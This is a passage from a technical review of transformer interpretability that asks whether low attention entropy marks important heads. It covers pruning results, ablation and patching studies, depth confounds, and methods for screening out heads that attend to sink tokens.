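| Heads in which attention to the block is blocked | 8B model | 4B model | 1.7B model |
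|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 89% | 85% | 90% |
| The 5% that attend to it most | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| A random 5% | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| The 1% that attend to it most | 53% | 42% | 25% |
| A random 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

The contrast with random heads is partly built into the experiment. About 90% of heads give the block less than 1% of their attention, so blocking that attention in a random set of heads removes almost nothing. The small number of heads that carry the signal is more informative. In the largest model, about 12 of 1,152 heads account for more than half of the possible change. The signal is less concentrated in the smallest model, where the top 1% of heads account for a quarter.

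A second experiment better tests whether attention to the block predicts importance, because it did not use attention to choose the heads. Zhu and colleagues ran the original model with reasoning turned off and replaced the output of each head in the first three quarters of the layers, one at a time, with that head's output in the trained model. They measured how far each replacement moved the model's activations towards those it has with reasoning turned on, as a share of the movement that training produced.

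The most influential head accounted for 44% of the movement in the largest model, 37% in the middle one and 54% in the smallest. These effects cannot be added together. They were almost the same on 60 responses that were not used to rank the heads. In all three models, the three heads with the largest effects were among the 5% that attended most to the block, but ranking heads by attention did not give exactly the same order as ranking them by effect. In the largest model, the head with the second-largest effect gave the block 8.6% of its attention, while the third gave it 10.6%.

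This is good evidence that particular heads carry the signal that separates the two modes. It does not show that every head in the top 5% matters, or that ranking heads by general sharpness would have found the same ones. Both experiments used fixed responses, so they measured changes in predictions and activations but not in answer accuracy.

### Keeping sharp heads when pruning

In pruning, a score only has to identify heads that the model can do without. Choi and colleagues start from a standard gradient-based score. They imagine multiplying a head's output by a number that is normally one, and average the size of the loss's derivative with respect to that number. The result estimates how much the loss would change if the head were removed. They then combine this importance, $\hat{I}_h$, with attention entropy, $\hat{H}_h$, after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1:

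$$S_h = \alpha \hat{I}_h + (1 - \alpha)(1 - \hat{H}_h).$$

The method removes the heads with the lowest $S_h$. Higher entropy lowers the score, so if two heads are equally important by gradient, the one with sharper attention stays.

Choi and colleagues were motivated partly by a film review that BERT misclassified after its heads were pruned by gradient-based importance alone. Some of the removed heads had attended strongly to words that express sentiment, while some of the remaining heads attended to uninformative words. They conclude that the importance score overlooked useful heads. But the example assumes that attending to meaningful words is a sign that a head is useful, and the debate over whether attention explains a model's predictions called that assumption into question.

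The pruning results are stronger evidence. The table gives BERT's average score on eight language tasks, where the unpruned model scored 86.80.

| Heads removed | Importance alone | Importance and entropy | Random | Sharpest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86.42 | 86.50 | 85.67 | 86.01 |
| 30% | 84.47 | 85.20 | 79.59 | 73.64 |
| 50% | 79.50 | 81.43 | 69.82 | 66.44 |

Adding entropy helped little when Choi and colleagues removed 10% of heads, and they describe importance alone as slightly better at that level. When they removed 50%, adding entropy raised the average score by 1.93 points. More than half of that gain came from CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, where the score rose from 59.48 to 68.52. The paper's headline improvement of 15.2% is this CoLA gain. On four of the eight tasks, the scores differed by less than 0.3 points in either direction.

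Some of the gain may come from something other than sharpness. Choi and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ for each task and pruning level, but pruning by importance alone has no setting to tune. It also removed heads mainly from the lower layers, while pruning by the combined score spread the removals through the model. A control that spread the removals without using entropy would show how much of the improvement comes from keeping sharp heads.

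The last column of the table gives the results of removing the sharpest heads first, which tests entropy on its own. Removing 30% or 50% of the heads this way did more damage than removing them at random, which supports the idea that sharp heads matter more on average. Removing 10% did slightly less damage than random removal, so the sharpest 14 or so of BERT's 144 heads were no more necessary than a random set of the same size, even though someone using entropy to explore the model would examine them first.

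## How well sharpness agrees with measured causal importance

Pruning tests compare whole sets of heads, so they provide little evidence of how well entropy predicts the effect of any one head. A researcher can test this by measuring each head's entropy and causal effect on the same inputs, then comparing the two rankings. Besides the pruning results of Choi and colleagues, two studies, by Gupta and colleagues and by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, test entropy itself against interventions. Neither gives much reason to trust entropy as a guide to individual heads. Other studies test a related score, such as how closely a head's attention matches a known pattern, so their results are only indirect evidence about entropy.

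### Measuring agreement

Spearman's rank correlation measures agreement across all heads. The researcher ranks the heads from sharpest to most diffuse, ranks them again from largest effect to smallest, and correlates the two sets of ranks. The result is 1 if the orders match, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are reversed.

Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ sharpest heads that are also among the $k$ heads with the largest effects. If the rankings are unrelated, the expected share is $k/N$ in a model with $N$ heads. With $k = 20$ and $N = 1{,}000$, the two lists would have 0.4 heads in common on average.

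Rank correlation and the overlap between top-ranked heads can give very different answers. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 heads affect a behaviour and these are also the 20 sharpest, in the same order. If the other 980 have negligible effects and fall in random order, the rank correlation is only about 0.06, even though selecting the 20 sharpest heads would find every head that matters. Now suppose the two rankings match except that the 20 heads with the largest effects are the most diffuse in the model. The correlation is 0.88, but the top 20 lists have no heads in common.

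Overlap is usually more useful for finding a circuit, because most heads may have little to do with the behaviour. Correlation is more informative for pruning, where the order of the less important heads also matters. It helps to report overlap for several values of $k$, since overlap at a single value can be high by chance.

Noise in the measured effects lowers both figures. If head effects measured on two separate samples of prompts correlate at 0.5, even a perfect predictor of the true effects would correlate with one sample's results at only about 0.7, the square root of 0.5. A low correlation between entropy and importance could therefore mean the researcher used too few prompts. Measuring the effects on two samples shows how high the correlation could have been.

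Near-ties can also make top-$k$ lists arbitrary. A model can have many heads whose entropy is almost exactly zero, and rounding error or the order in which the software lists the heads may then decide which ones make the top $k$.

### The depth confound

Entropy and importance can both vary with depth, which can hide a relationship between them or create a false one. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that early layers tend to be important and their heads tend to have diffuse attention. The table uses made-up figures for six heads to show how this could affect a comparison.

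| Layer | Entropy (nats) | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 3.0 | 5 |
| Early | 2.8 | 6 |
| Early | 2.6 | 7 |
| Late | 1.4 | 1 |
| Late | 1.2 | 2 |
| Late | 1.0 | 3 |

Within each layer, sharper heads matter more, and the rank correlation between sharpness and effect is 1. Across all six heads, the correlation is −0.54 because the diffuse heads are in the layer that matters more.

Depth can also inflate agreement. Suppose a model has 32 layers of 32 heads, and the 20 sharpest heads and the 20 with the largest effects each consist of ten heads from layer 10 and ten from layer 11. Even if entropy and effect are unrelated within those layers, the two lists would share 6.25 heads on average, compared with 0.39 for two lists of 20 drawn at random from the whole model. A researcher who found six heads in common might credit entropy, but picking ten heads at random from each of the two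 layers would do as well on average.

To control for depth, researchers can compare heads within their own layers. They can compute the rank correlation between entropy and causal importance in each layer and average the results, or replace every value with its rank in the layer before comparing all heads together. To find out how much overlap between the sharpest and most important heads depth alone would produce, they can shuffle the entropies among the heads of each layer many times and recompute the overlap each time. A layer with few heads provides little evidence on its own, because with three heads the two rankings match by chance one time in six.

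Layer-relative scores, such as those of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, also adjust for depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, a value vector of length 1.0 may be the longest of any head's in the first layer but the shortest in the last, so a single cutoff for the whole model would mostly sort heads by layer.

### Entropy and effect in TabPFN

Gupta and colleagues measured entropy, ablation effects and patching effects in TabPFN-2.5. The model has 18 layers, each with three heads that attend between blocks of features. Their two synthetic tasks were computing $a \cdot b + c$ and computing the square of the sum of 50 features.

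For each head number, the table gives the lowest normalised entropy and the largest effects, with the layer in brackets. Layers are numbered from 0, and the entropies come from only five of the 18 layers. Ablation effects and the first task's patching effects are in standard deviations. The second task's patching effects are the percentage of the gap between the corrupted and clean predictions that patching closed.

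| Task and measure | Head 0 | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a \cdot b + c$: lowest entropy | 0.22 (0) | 0.61 (0) | 0.21 (6) |
| $a \cdot b + c$: largest ablation effect | 0.015 (13) | 0.016 (12) | 0.076 (0) |
| $a \cdot b + c$: largest patching effect | 0.228 (13) | 0.196 (12) | 0.228 (6) |
| 50 features: lowest entropy | 0.22 (0) | 0.63 (6) | 0.21 (6) |
| 50 features: largest ablation effect | 0.023 (15) | 0.035 (17) | 0.074 (16) |
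| 50 features: largest patching effect | 13.2% (5) | −25.5% (17) | −18.5% (13) |

Layer 0 allows the clearest comparison because its three heads are at the same depth. Heads 0 and 2, the pair mentioned earlier, have equal entropy but very different ablation effects on the first task. The result is similar on the second task, where head 2 has slightly higher entropy than head 0 (0.24 against 0.22), yet ablating head 2 shifts the prediction by 0.066 standard deviations, while ablating head 0 has almost no effect.

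Comparisons down the columns of the table are less reliable. In a standard transformer, heads with the same number in different layers are different heads with separate weights. The head with the lowest entropy in a column is often not the one with the largest ablation effect. For head 2, the lowest entropy is in layer 6 on both tasks, but the largest ablation effects are in layers 0 and 16.

With that caution, the results for head 1 suggest that diffuse heads can matter too. Its entropy is at least 0.61 in every layer reported, which on the second task is equivalent to attending equally to about nine of the 35 blocks. Its largest ablation effect exceeds head 0's on both tasks, although the difference on the first is negligible. On the second task, head 1 also has the largest patching effect of the three heads in absolute value. That task requires a sum over all 50 features, so a head that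 averages over many blocks could well be useful.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that selective attention is necessary but not sufficient for a head to matter. The comparison in layer 0 supports the claim that it is not sufficient. The results for head 1 make it harder to accept that selective attention is necessary, unless head 1 is much sharper in layers 12 and 17 than in the layers reported.

Gupta and colleagues also argue that entropy and patching point to the same layers for head 2. The two measures agree on the first task, where entropy is lowest and patching has its largest effect in layer 6. On the second task, patching has its largest effect in layer 13, where entropy is low (0.31) but not as low as in layer 6 (0.21). Patching in layer 13 also moved the prediction further from the clean one, which the researchers attribute to the two runs having diverged by that depth. With entropies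 from only five layers, one clear match and one partial match are weak evidence. Gupta and colleagues treat the match as one signal among several, not as a way to identify important heads.

How well entropy seems to predict importance also depends on the intervention. On the first task, head 2 is about five times as important as the other two heads when measured by ablation, but patching gives all three similar peaks, even though head 1's attention is much more diffuse. Ablation tests whether the model needs a head's output, while patching tests whether that output carries the difference between the clean and corrupted inputs. Entropy could agree with one measure and not the other, so a claim about agreement should name the intervention.

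The pair of heads in layer 0 shows that the entropy score can fail as a guide to importance, and head 2's ablation effect there barely changed when the sample grew from 64 to 512. These results don't establish how entropy relates to importance in general, because they cover only two synthetic tasks and 54 heads, and TabPFN works on tables instead of text.

### Low entropy as a sign of inactivity

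Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested the opposite reading of sharpness, suspecting that a head with low mean entropy may be inactive because its attention may be concentrated on a few tokens that contribute little. Their 12 scores include entropy, the weight on the first token, and the lengths of value vectors and of the head's output. They considered treating very diffuse heads as inactive too, but decided against it because such heads are common in the early layers.

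Their experiment covers 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each score, they chose seven cutoffs intended to select from none to 30% of the heads. On each test question, they zeroed the output of every head that met the cutoff for that question, so a head could be active on one question and not on the next. They then measured accuracy over the whole test. They also zeroed random heads for comparison.

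Zeroing sharp heads should do more damage than zeroing the same number of random heads if sharp heads usually matter, and less if they are usually inactive. A useful score for inactivity should let researchers zero many heads with little loss of accuracy.

For each benchmark, the table shows the number of models on which each type of score allowed the most heads to be zeroed while keeping accuracy within 1% of the intact model's. The benchmarks are MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects), PIQA (physical common sense) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to).

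| Benchmark | Length of head output | Length of value vectors | Weight on first token | Low entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 10 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| PIQA | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| WinoGrande | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Low entropy was never the best score in the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The average length of a head's output vector, relative to the layer, was the best score for 8 of the 14 models on MMLU. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ranked the scores by accuracy over the whole range of cutoffs, it again came first for 8 models and was among the top three for 13. It probably does better than entropy because it depends on the content of a head's output as well as where the head attends.

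This result is evidence that low entropy is not a reliable sign of inactivity, but it does not show that sharp heads matter. A model's sharpest heads may include both inactive and essential ones. Zeroing them all together would then lower accuracy because of the essential heads, so low entropy would do poorly as a score for inactivity even if many of the heads it selected were inactive.

Using the best score for each model, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero on average about 12% of heads on MMLU, 21% on PIQA and 14% on WinoGrande while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share on MMLU was 17%, or about 175 of 1,024 heads. These averages are slightly inflated because they use whichever of 11 scores did best on the test questions themselves. The effect seems to be small, since for three models relative output length alone gave an average of 8.6% on MMLU,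 compared with 9.1% for the best score.

Many heads therefore make little difference to a given benchmark, at least when the model only has to choose an answer in a single pass. A ranking of these heads by effect would be mostly noise, which is another reason to expect a low rank correlation between entropy and importance. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did not test longer responses, where zeroing even one head that matters could spoil the rest of the text.

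### Whether entropy adds to a causal estimate

Choi and colleagues add entropy to their gradient-based pruning score, which can help only if the two measures rank heads differently.

Choi and colleagues offer a proof that the two scores are complementary. It considers how each score changes as a head's attention weights change, and concludes that the two directions of change are perpendicular on average. Let $u$ be the direction for gradient-based importance and $v$ the direction for entropy, each adjusted so that the weights still sum to one. The average of their dot product is

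$$\mathbb{E}[u \cdot v] = \operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(u, v) + \mathbb{E}[u] \cdot \mathbb{E}[v].$$

The proof assumes that both terms on the right are zero, so the conclusion follows immediately. Whether this assumption holds in a trained model has to be tested empirically. Even if it holds, the result only covers small changes to one head's weights, not how different heads rank, so it doesn't show whether sharp heads tend to be important.

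Choi and colleagues also derive a limit on how much worse a pruned model could perform on new data than on the sample used to evaluate it. For a pruned head $h$, let $D_h$ be one minus its normalised entropy, averaged over that sample. The limit has the form

$$C\sqrt{\sum_{h\ \text{pruned}} D_h} + \frac{B}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples in the sample and $B$ and $C$ do not depend on which heads are pruned, if the number pruned is fixed. Pruning sharp heads raises the limit more than pruning diffuse ones, and Choi and colleagues take this as a reason to keep sharp heads.

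But $C$ contains the length of the longest value vector of any head in the model. Pruning a sharp head that writes only zeros would therefore raise the limit as much as pruning an equally sharp head that writes large vectors, even though pruning the first wouldn't change the model's predictions. The limit is also only an upper bound, so a higher limit doesn't mean the pruned model will do worse.

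The gradient-based score can be similar for two heads with very different attention patterns if their outputs are comparable. Choi and colleagues see this as a weakness, but it is the right behaviour for a measure of causal importance. Suppose two heads in the same layer write the same vectors at every position, one by attending to a single token and the other by averaging over many. Removing either one has exactly the same effect on the model, so the difference in their entropy doesn't reflect a difference in how much they contribute.

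The better argument for adding entropy is that it improves BERT's scores after heavy pruning. The gradient-based score estimates the effect of removing one head from an intact model, so it may become inaccurate after half the heads are gone. A second score could help correct such errors even if it doesn't predict importance well on its own.

### Studies of related scores

In an early comparison on translation models, Voita and colleagues (2019) used a measure closely related to entropy. They defined a head's confidence as its largest attention weight, averaged over tokens and ignoring weight on the end-of-sentence symbol. They compared confidence with relevance, an estimate of how much each head contributed to the model's predictions, calculated by tracing the predictions back through the network. The two broadly agreed, but the most relevant head in the first layer, which attended to the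 rarest words in a sentence, had low confidence. The comparison supports a loose link between sharpness and importance, though relevance does not measure the effect of intervening on a head.

Research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, has compared induction heads with function-vector heads. Researchers usually identify induction heads by their attention pattern, but they identify function-vector heads by the effect of their outputs. Function-vector heads produce a compact representation of a task, and inserting it into another run can make the model perform the task without examples. Gupta and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt (2025), among others, for the view that function-vector heads are the main drivers of learning from a few examples. Choosing heads by an attention pattern that seems to explain a behaviour may therefore miss the heads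 that matter most for it. The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because researchers choose them for their effect on similar tasks. It is also weak evidence about entropy, since an induction head is defined by which token it attends to and not by sharpness alone.

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) measured the effect of every head in two small models and compared the results with a score derived from extracted circuits. They trained transformers with 1,024 heads to predict the next step of short logical proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. One model was dense, and the other was trained so that 75% of its weights were zero. They extracted circuits for each of nine tasks and gave every head a routing score, the number of selected connections in the circuit that pass through the head.

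The routing score doesn't measure sharpness, or even how much a head attends to anything, so it is not a substitute for entropy. But the comparison shows how to test a ranking of heads against interventions, and what can go wrong.

For each of nine tasks, Sheng and Fu selected the ten heads with the highest routing scores. They also measured how much the model's loss on the correct answer changed when they replaced the output of each of the 1,024 heads, first with its average and then with its output on a different prompt. They counted how many of the 90 selections were among the 100 heads with the largest effects on the same task.

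| Intervention | Dense model | Sparse model | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace output with its average | 31 of 90 | 46 of 90 | 8.8 |
| Replace output with that from another prompt | 32 of 90 | 39 of 90 | 8.8 |

The selected heads were in the top tenth by effect 3.5 to 5.2 times as often as chance would predict. But the top tenth is a generous target, and in three of the four comparisons most of the selected heads were outside it. A researcher who took the routing scores as proof of importance would often be wrong about individual heads.

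The comparison with chance also does not account for depth, because the chance figure assumes a random draw from the whole model, while the selected heads cluster in particular layers. If one layer of 128 heads contained 50 of the 100 most important heads, choosing 90 heads at random within that layer would give about 35 hits, more than the routing score achieved in the dense model. Sheng and Fu do not report such a concentration, so this example is only hypothetical. Drawing random heads from the same layers as the selected heads would show how much of the agreement comes from choosing the right layers.

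Ties add further doubt, because many heads had the same routing score and the software ranked tied heads in the order it listed them. With this rule, the top-ten lists for the dense and sparse models seemed to overlap substantially. On prompts that both models answered correctly, the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in either averaged 0.67. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the average fell to 0.03, so much of the apparent overlap came from the listing order.

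Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested heads chosen because their attention made biological sense. The study used an 18-layer version of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, with each gene as a token. Kendiukhov ranked all 324 heads, 18 per layer, by how well their attention matched known cases of one gene regulating another, which measures agreement with biology rather than sharpness.

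Kendiukhov measured the model's behaviour by how well its attention between genes predicted which genes would respond when researchers suppressed another gene. The score is the probability that a gene that responded ranks above one that did not, so 0.5 is chance. The intact model scored 0.704.

| Heads ablated | Score | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | |
| Best 5 by match with known regulation | 0.704 | No |
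| Best 20 | 0.703 | No |
| Best 50 | 0.701 | No |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 | Yes |
| Worst 5 | 0.706 | Yes, an improvement |

The heads whose attention best matched known regulation were therefore less important than random heads on this measure, although all the differences are small. Kendiukhov also kept the best-matching heads but made them attend equally to every gene, which raises their entropy to its maximum. The score was still 0.704 for the top five and 0.703 for the top ten, so their selective attention seems to have contributed almost nothing to the score.

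Ablating the same heads did, however, change the model's logits 23 times as much as ablating the same number of random heads. This confirms that the intervention worked and shows that a head's importance can depend heavily on the metric. One could reasonably call these heads important to Geneformer's predictions, but not to how well its attention predicts the response to gene suppression.

Depth may explain both results. The match with known regulation is strongest in late layers, so many of the ablated heads were probably late in the model. Kendiukhov also reports the intact model's score, 0.704, for attention in layer 13. If the ablation experiments took their scores from that layer's attention, later changes could not affect them. This would explain why ablating every head in layer 14, or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, left the score at exactly 0.704. Random heads would include some from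 early layers, which can affect all later layers, while late heads influence the logits more directly. Comparing the best-matching heads with random heads from the same layers would separate the effect of depth from the effect of attending to known regulators.

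## Screening out heads that attend to a sink token

The most common false positive in an entropy ranking is a head whose entropy is low because almost all its attention goes to a sink token, which also makes its output very small. In LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). A ranking by raw entropy can therefore mostly reflect how strongly each head attends to the first token.

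### Why models have sink tokens

Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head must always attend to something. When no token holds anything useful, the head can put nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, and so add almost nothing to the residual stream.

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) reproduced this in a transformer with one layer and one head. Its training sequences began with a start token, and most characters depended only on the character before them. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" or the space), the next character copied the one before the trigger. The trained head attended to the character to be copied when it was at a trigger, and mainly to the start token, which had the shortest value vector, everywhere else. Zeroing the attention layer made the copying worse than random guessing but did not affect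 the other predictions.

Guo and colleagues call a head active on a token if it contributes substantially to the residual stream there, and dormant if it contributes little. They analyze training to explain why the start token has both heavy attention and a small value vector. If the start token's value vector is small, attending to it keeps out unhelpful information from other tokens, so training raises its attention scores. Heavy attention then adds that value vector to many predictions, so training shrinks it further. Replacing softmax with ReLU, which doesn't force the weights to sum to one, removed both effects in the small model.

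The first token suits this role because the causal mask lets every later position attend to it. Guo and colleagues found that in OLMo, a language model with no special start token, whichever token came first acted as the sink.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, describe the weight on the sink as an implicit gate. Let $s_i$ be that weight in row $i$, and let $\tilde{A}_{ij} = A_{ij}/(1 - s_i)$ be the other weights after rescaling them to sum to one. If the sink's value vector is zero, the head's weighted average is

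$$r_i = (1 - s_i) \sum_{j \neq \text{sink}} \tilde{A}_{ij} v_j.$$

With a sink weight of 0.95, the result is 5% as long as it would be if the head divided all its attention among the other tokens in the same proportions.

### Computing the screen

The screen needs only attention patterns from the inputs that produce the behaviour.

1. For each head, average the weight on the first token over rows. This is the head's sink score. Compute the same average for delimiters such as full stops and line breaks.
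2. Remove the columns of the tokens that act as sinks, and divide the remaining weights in each row by their sum.
3. Recompute the entropy, and record the average share of attention that remained after step 2.

Suppose a row gives 0.90 to the first token and 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 to three others. Its entropy is 0.41 nats, which is an effective count of 1.5 tokens. Removing the first token and renormalizing changes the weights to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and raises the entropy to 0.90 nats, an effective count of 2.5 tokens. The head is therefore less selective among the tokens that could carry information than it first appeared.

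With a single sink, the raw entropy $H_i$ and the masked entropy $\tilde{H}_i$ have a simple relationship:

$$H_i = -s_i \ln s_i - (1 - s_i)\ln(1 - s_i) + (1 - s_i)\tilde{H}_i.$$

A large $s_i$ keeps the raw entropy low however the rest of the head's attention is spread. If a head puts 0.90 of its attention on the sink and spreads the other 0.10 evenly over 1,000 tokens, its raw entropy is only 1.02 nats, an effective count of 2.8 tokens. Its masked entropy is 6.91 nats, which gives the correct count of 1,000.

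Masked entropy can also mislead in the other direction, because the rescaled row may describe a negligible share of the attention. Weights of 0.9990, 0.0006, 0.0003 and 0.0001 also become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after masking and rescaling, but those three tokens together receive only 0.1% of the attention. Reports of masked entropy therefore need to include the share of attention that remains after masking.

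Averaging over rows makes this problem worse. For example, suppose that in 99 of 100 rows from a long text, a head puts 0.999 of its attention on the sink and spreads the rest evenly over 100 tokens. In the remaining row, it puts 0.05 on the sink and 0.95 on a single other token. The plain average of masked entropy is 4.56 nats, so the head looks diffuse, although it is sharp in the only row where it attends to much besides the sink. Weighting each row by its non-sink attention, $1 - s_i$, lowers the average to 0.43 nats.

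Short rows also distort the sink score, because they contain few tokens besides the first. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the available tokens scores 0.29 on a ten-token prompt but less than 0.01 on a text of 1,000 tokens, so a cutoff chosen on long texts will flag too many heads on short prompts. Masking the first token leaves the first row empty and the second with only one token, so it is best to leave out both rows.

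### Which tokens to mask

Guo and colleagues found that on the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", both the first token and the full stop acted as sinks in OLMo. But a token's type doesn't determine whether it is a sink. Sinks typically have very long residual stream vectors. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that at layer 2 of Mistral-7B, the start token and the first line break have vectors hundreds of times as long as the median token's, while later line breaks have vectors of ordinary length.

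Masking every delimiter can therefore remove real targets. For example, the head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from one line break to the previous one would lose the attention that helps it compute line widths. Fu and colleagues note that punctuation often gathers information from the tokens before it, and suggest looking for tokens that receive high attention and have a short value vector. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, count a token as a sink if its cosine similarity with the start token exceeds 0.95.

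Masking only the first token may leave some sinks in place. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* describes the first few dozen tokens of a document as anchors, which draw attention without holding content useful at the position attending to them. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that the sink may not be the first token, so if a head's masked entropy is still close to zero, it helps to check which column of the attention matrix holds the weight.

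Some newer models need a different calculation. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, adds a learned number to the softmax denominator, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than one. The sink score should include the missing weight, and the row needs rescaling before entropy is calculated. Fu and colleagues point out that the first token can still draw heavy attention in a model with a learned sink, as in DeepSeek-V4, so the score should count both the first token's weight and the missing weight. Qwen3-Next instead multiplies each head's output by a learned gate, and neither the sink score nor the masked entropy reflects this.

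### Evidence that heads with high sink scores do little

Guo and colleagues found a clear example of a head that is dormant on some texts and active on others. In Llama 2-7B, head 25 in layer 16 attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia text but not on code from GitHub. Zeroing the head's output raised the model's loss considerably on code but barely changed it on Wikipedia text. They report that many other heads also depend on context, and that they featured this one because the conditions that activate it are easy to interpret.

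A sink score from general text could therefore wrongly rule out a head that matters for code. Averaging over a whole prompt can cause the same mistake. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) identified heads that let a model perform off-by-one addition, and found that many of them attend to the start token, mostly at positions that don't matter to the task. Those heads could have high average sink scores even though they contribute to the addition.

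Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, measured each head's sink score on MMLU questions in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, then ablated heads one at a time by zeroing their part of the output projection. Ablating a head with a high score left accuracy close to the intact model's. Ablating heads with low scores had more varied effects, including some clear drops. A high score was thus a fairly good sign that MMLU accuracy didn't depend on that head, but a low score didn't show that a head mattered.

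Depth could explain part of this result. High sink scores are concentrated in later layers, where ablating a head tends to have little effect. Similarly, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examined three models with about a billion parameters at ten points in training and found no head in the first two layers that attended to the first token strongly enough to meet its threshold. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, Sok and colleagues found raised sink scores in early layers, where ablation sometimes lowered accuracy. As with entropy, comparing heads within each layer would control for depth.

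The choice of test matters even more. Sok and colleagues also pruned the heads with the highest sink scores. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MMLU fell only from 70.1% to 69.0%, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems that require written working, fell from 86.1% to 31.7%. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 71.5% to 66.7%. Other pruning methods did worse on GSM8K, so the sink score was the best guide of those tested. But heads that seem to do little when a model picks an answer from a list may be necessary when it has to write out a solution.

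Fu and colleagues tested the sink's value vector instead of the whole head. After the model had stored its keys and values for the prompt, they set the first token's value vector to zero, either in every head or only in heads with a sink score above 0.75. The table gives accuracy on MMLU and the average over nine benchmarks.

| Heads with the first token's value zeroed | Qwen3-8B, MMLU | Qwen3-8B, average | Qwen3-14B, MMLU | Qwen3-14B, average |
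|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.42 | 70.36 | 79.05 | 66.91 |
| Sink score above 0.75 | 75.46 | 70.38 | 79.05 | 67.09 |
| All | 50.27 | 64.10 | 74.67 | 65.90 |

In heads with high sink scores, zeroing the first token's value vector made almost no difference on average, as the mechanism predicts. Fu and colleagues also describe the drop from zeroing it in all heads as negligible, but the smaller model lost 25 points on MMLU. That vector therefore seems to matter in at least some heads that attend to the first token less. Masking the first token's column in those heads would hide part of what they use.

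Zeroing the sink's value vector also leaves the rest of each head intact. A head with a sink score of 0.8 still gives 20% of its attention to other tokens, and the information it takes from them is unchanged. The result is evidence that these heads can function without information from the first token, but it doesn't show that the heads can be removed without harming the model.

### Evidence that some of them matter

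In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) ablated heads one at a time in Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes video, audio and text. They measured the effect on a benchmark that tests whether sounds lead the model to report things that aren't in the video, and whether images lead it to report sounds that aren't in the audio. The table shows the change in performance for the six heads they list.

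| Layer and head | Sink score | Change when sound may mislead | Change when video may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 14 | 0.877 | −2.55% | −0.13% |
| 24, 10 | 0.776 | −3.43% | −0.48% |
| 15, 3 | 0.755 | +0.88% | +0.48% |
| 14, 12 | 0.750 | −1.32% | −0.44% |
| 11, 6 | 0.700 | +0.62% | +0.09% |
| 18, 12 | 0.663 | +0.26% | +0.87% |

The second and third heads have nearly the same sink score, but ablating one hurt performance and ablating the other helped. If these effects are real, neither head is inactive, since removing a head that writes nothing can't change a model's performance. But both examples come from a larger set of ablations, and some ablations in any such set will appear to help or hurt by chance. Repeating them on new questions would show which of the smaller effects persist.

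A head that gives 78% of its attention to a sink could affect the output through what it reads with the other 22%, or through the sink's own value vector. Yoo and colleagues favour the second explanation. Since most positions attend strongly to the sink, its value vector acts as a bias that the head adds at almost every position. Applying the test from Fu and colleagues to each of the six heads could distinguish the two explanations. If zeroing the sink's value vector did as much damage as ablating the head, the bias would account for the effect.

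Yoo and colleagues also disrupted the sink throughout the model by zeroing the largest entry in its key vectors. Attention moved to other tokens, and accuracy on two video benchmarks fell from 65.8% to 61.3% and from 54.1% to 48.6%. They take this as evidence that the sink's keys carry useful information. But the result also fits the view that sinks let heads do nothing, because heads without a sink would have to output something from the other tokens.

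A short value vector can have a large effect, depending on its direction. Cunningham and Cirone argue that sinks actively suppress information, because the first token's value vector points away from those of other tokens. Suppose the other tokens receive 0.1 of the attention, and the average of their value vectors, with weights rescaled to sum to 1, has length 1. Together they contribute a vector of length 0.1 to the head's output. A sink with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 in the opposite direction contributes a vector of length 0.09, cancelling 90% of the other tokens' contribution. Zeroing this sink's value vector would make the head's output ten times as long.

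### No-op and broadcast sinks

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sink in vision transformers. A no-op sink has a value vector close to zero, so a head that attends to it leaves the residual stream nearly unchanged. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary length, so a head that attends to it adds much the same vector to many positions. Both produce the same bright column in a plot of the attention pattern and give low entropy.

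They prove that a strong no-op sink must have a short value vector. Suppose every position in some set gives the sink a weight of at least $1 - \epsilon$, and the head's output there is never longer than $\delta$. If $V$ is the length of the longest value vector, the sink's value vector $v_s$ satisfies

$$\|v_s\| \leq \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1 - \epsilon}.$$

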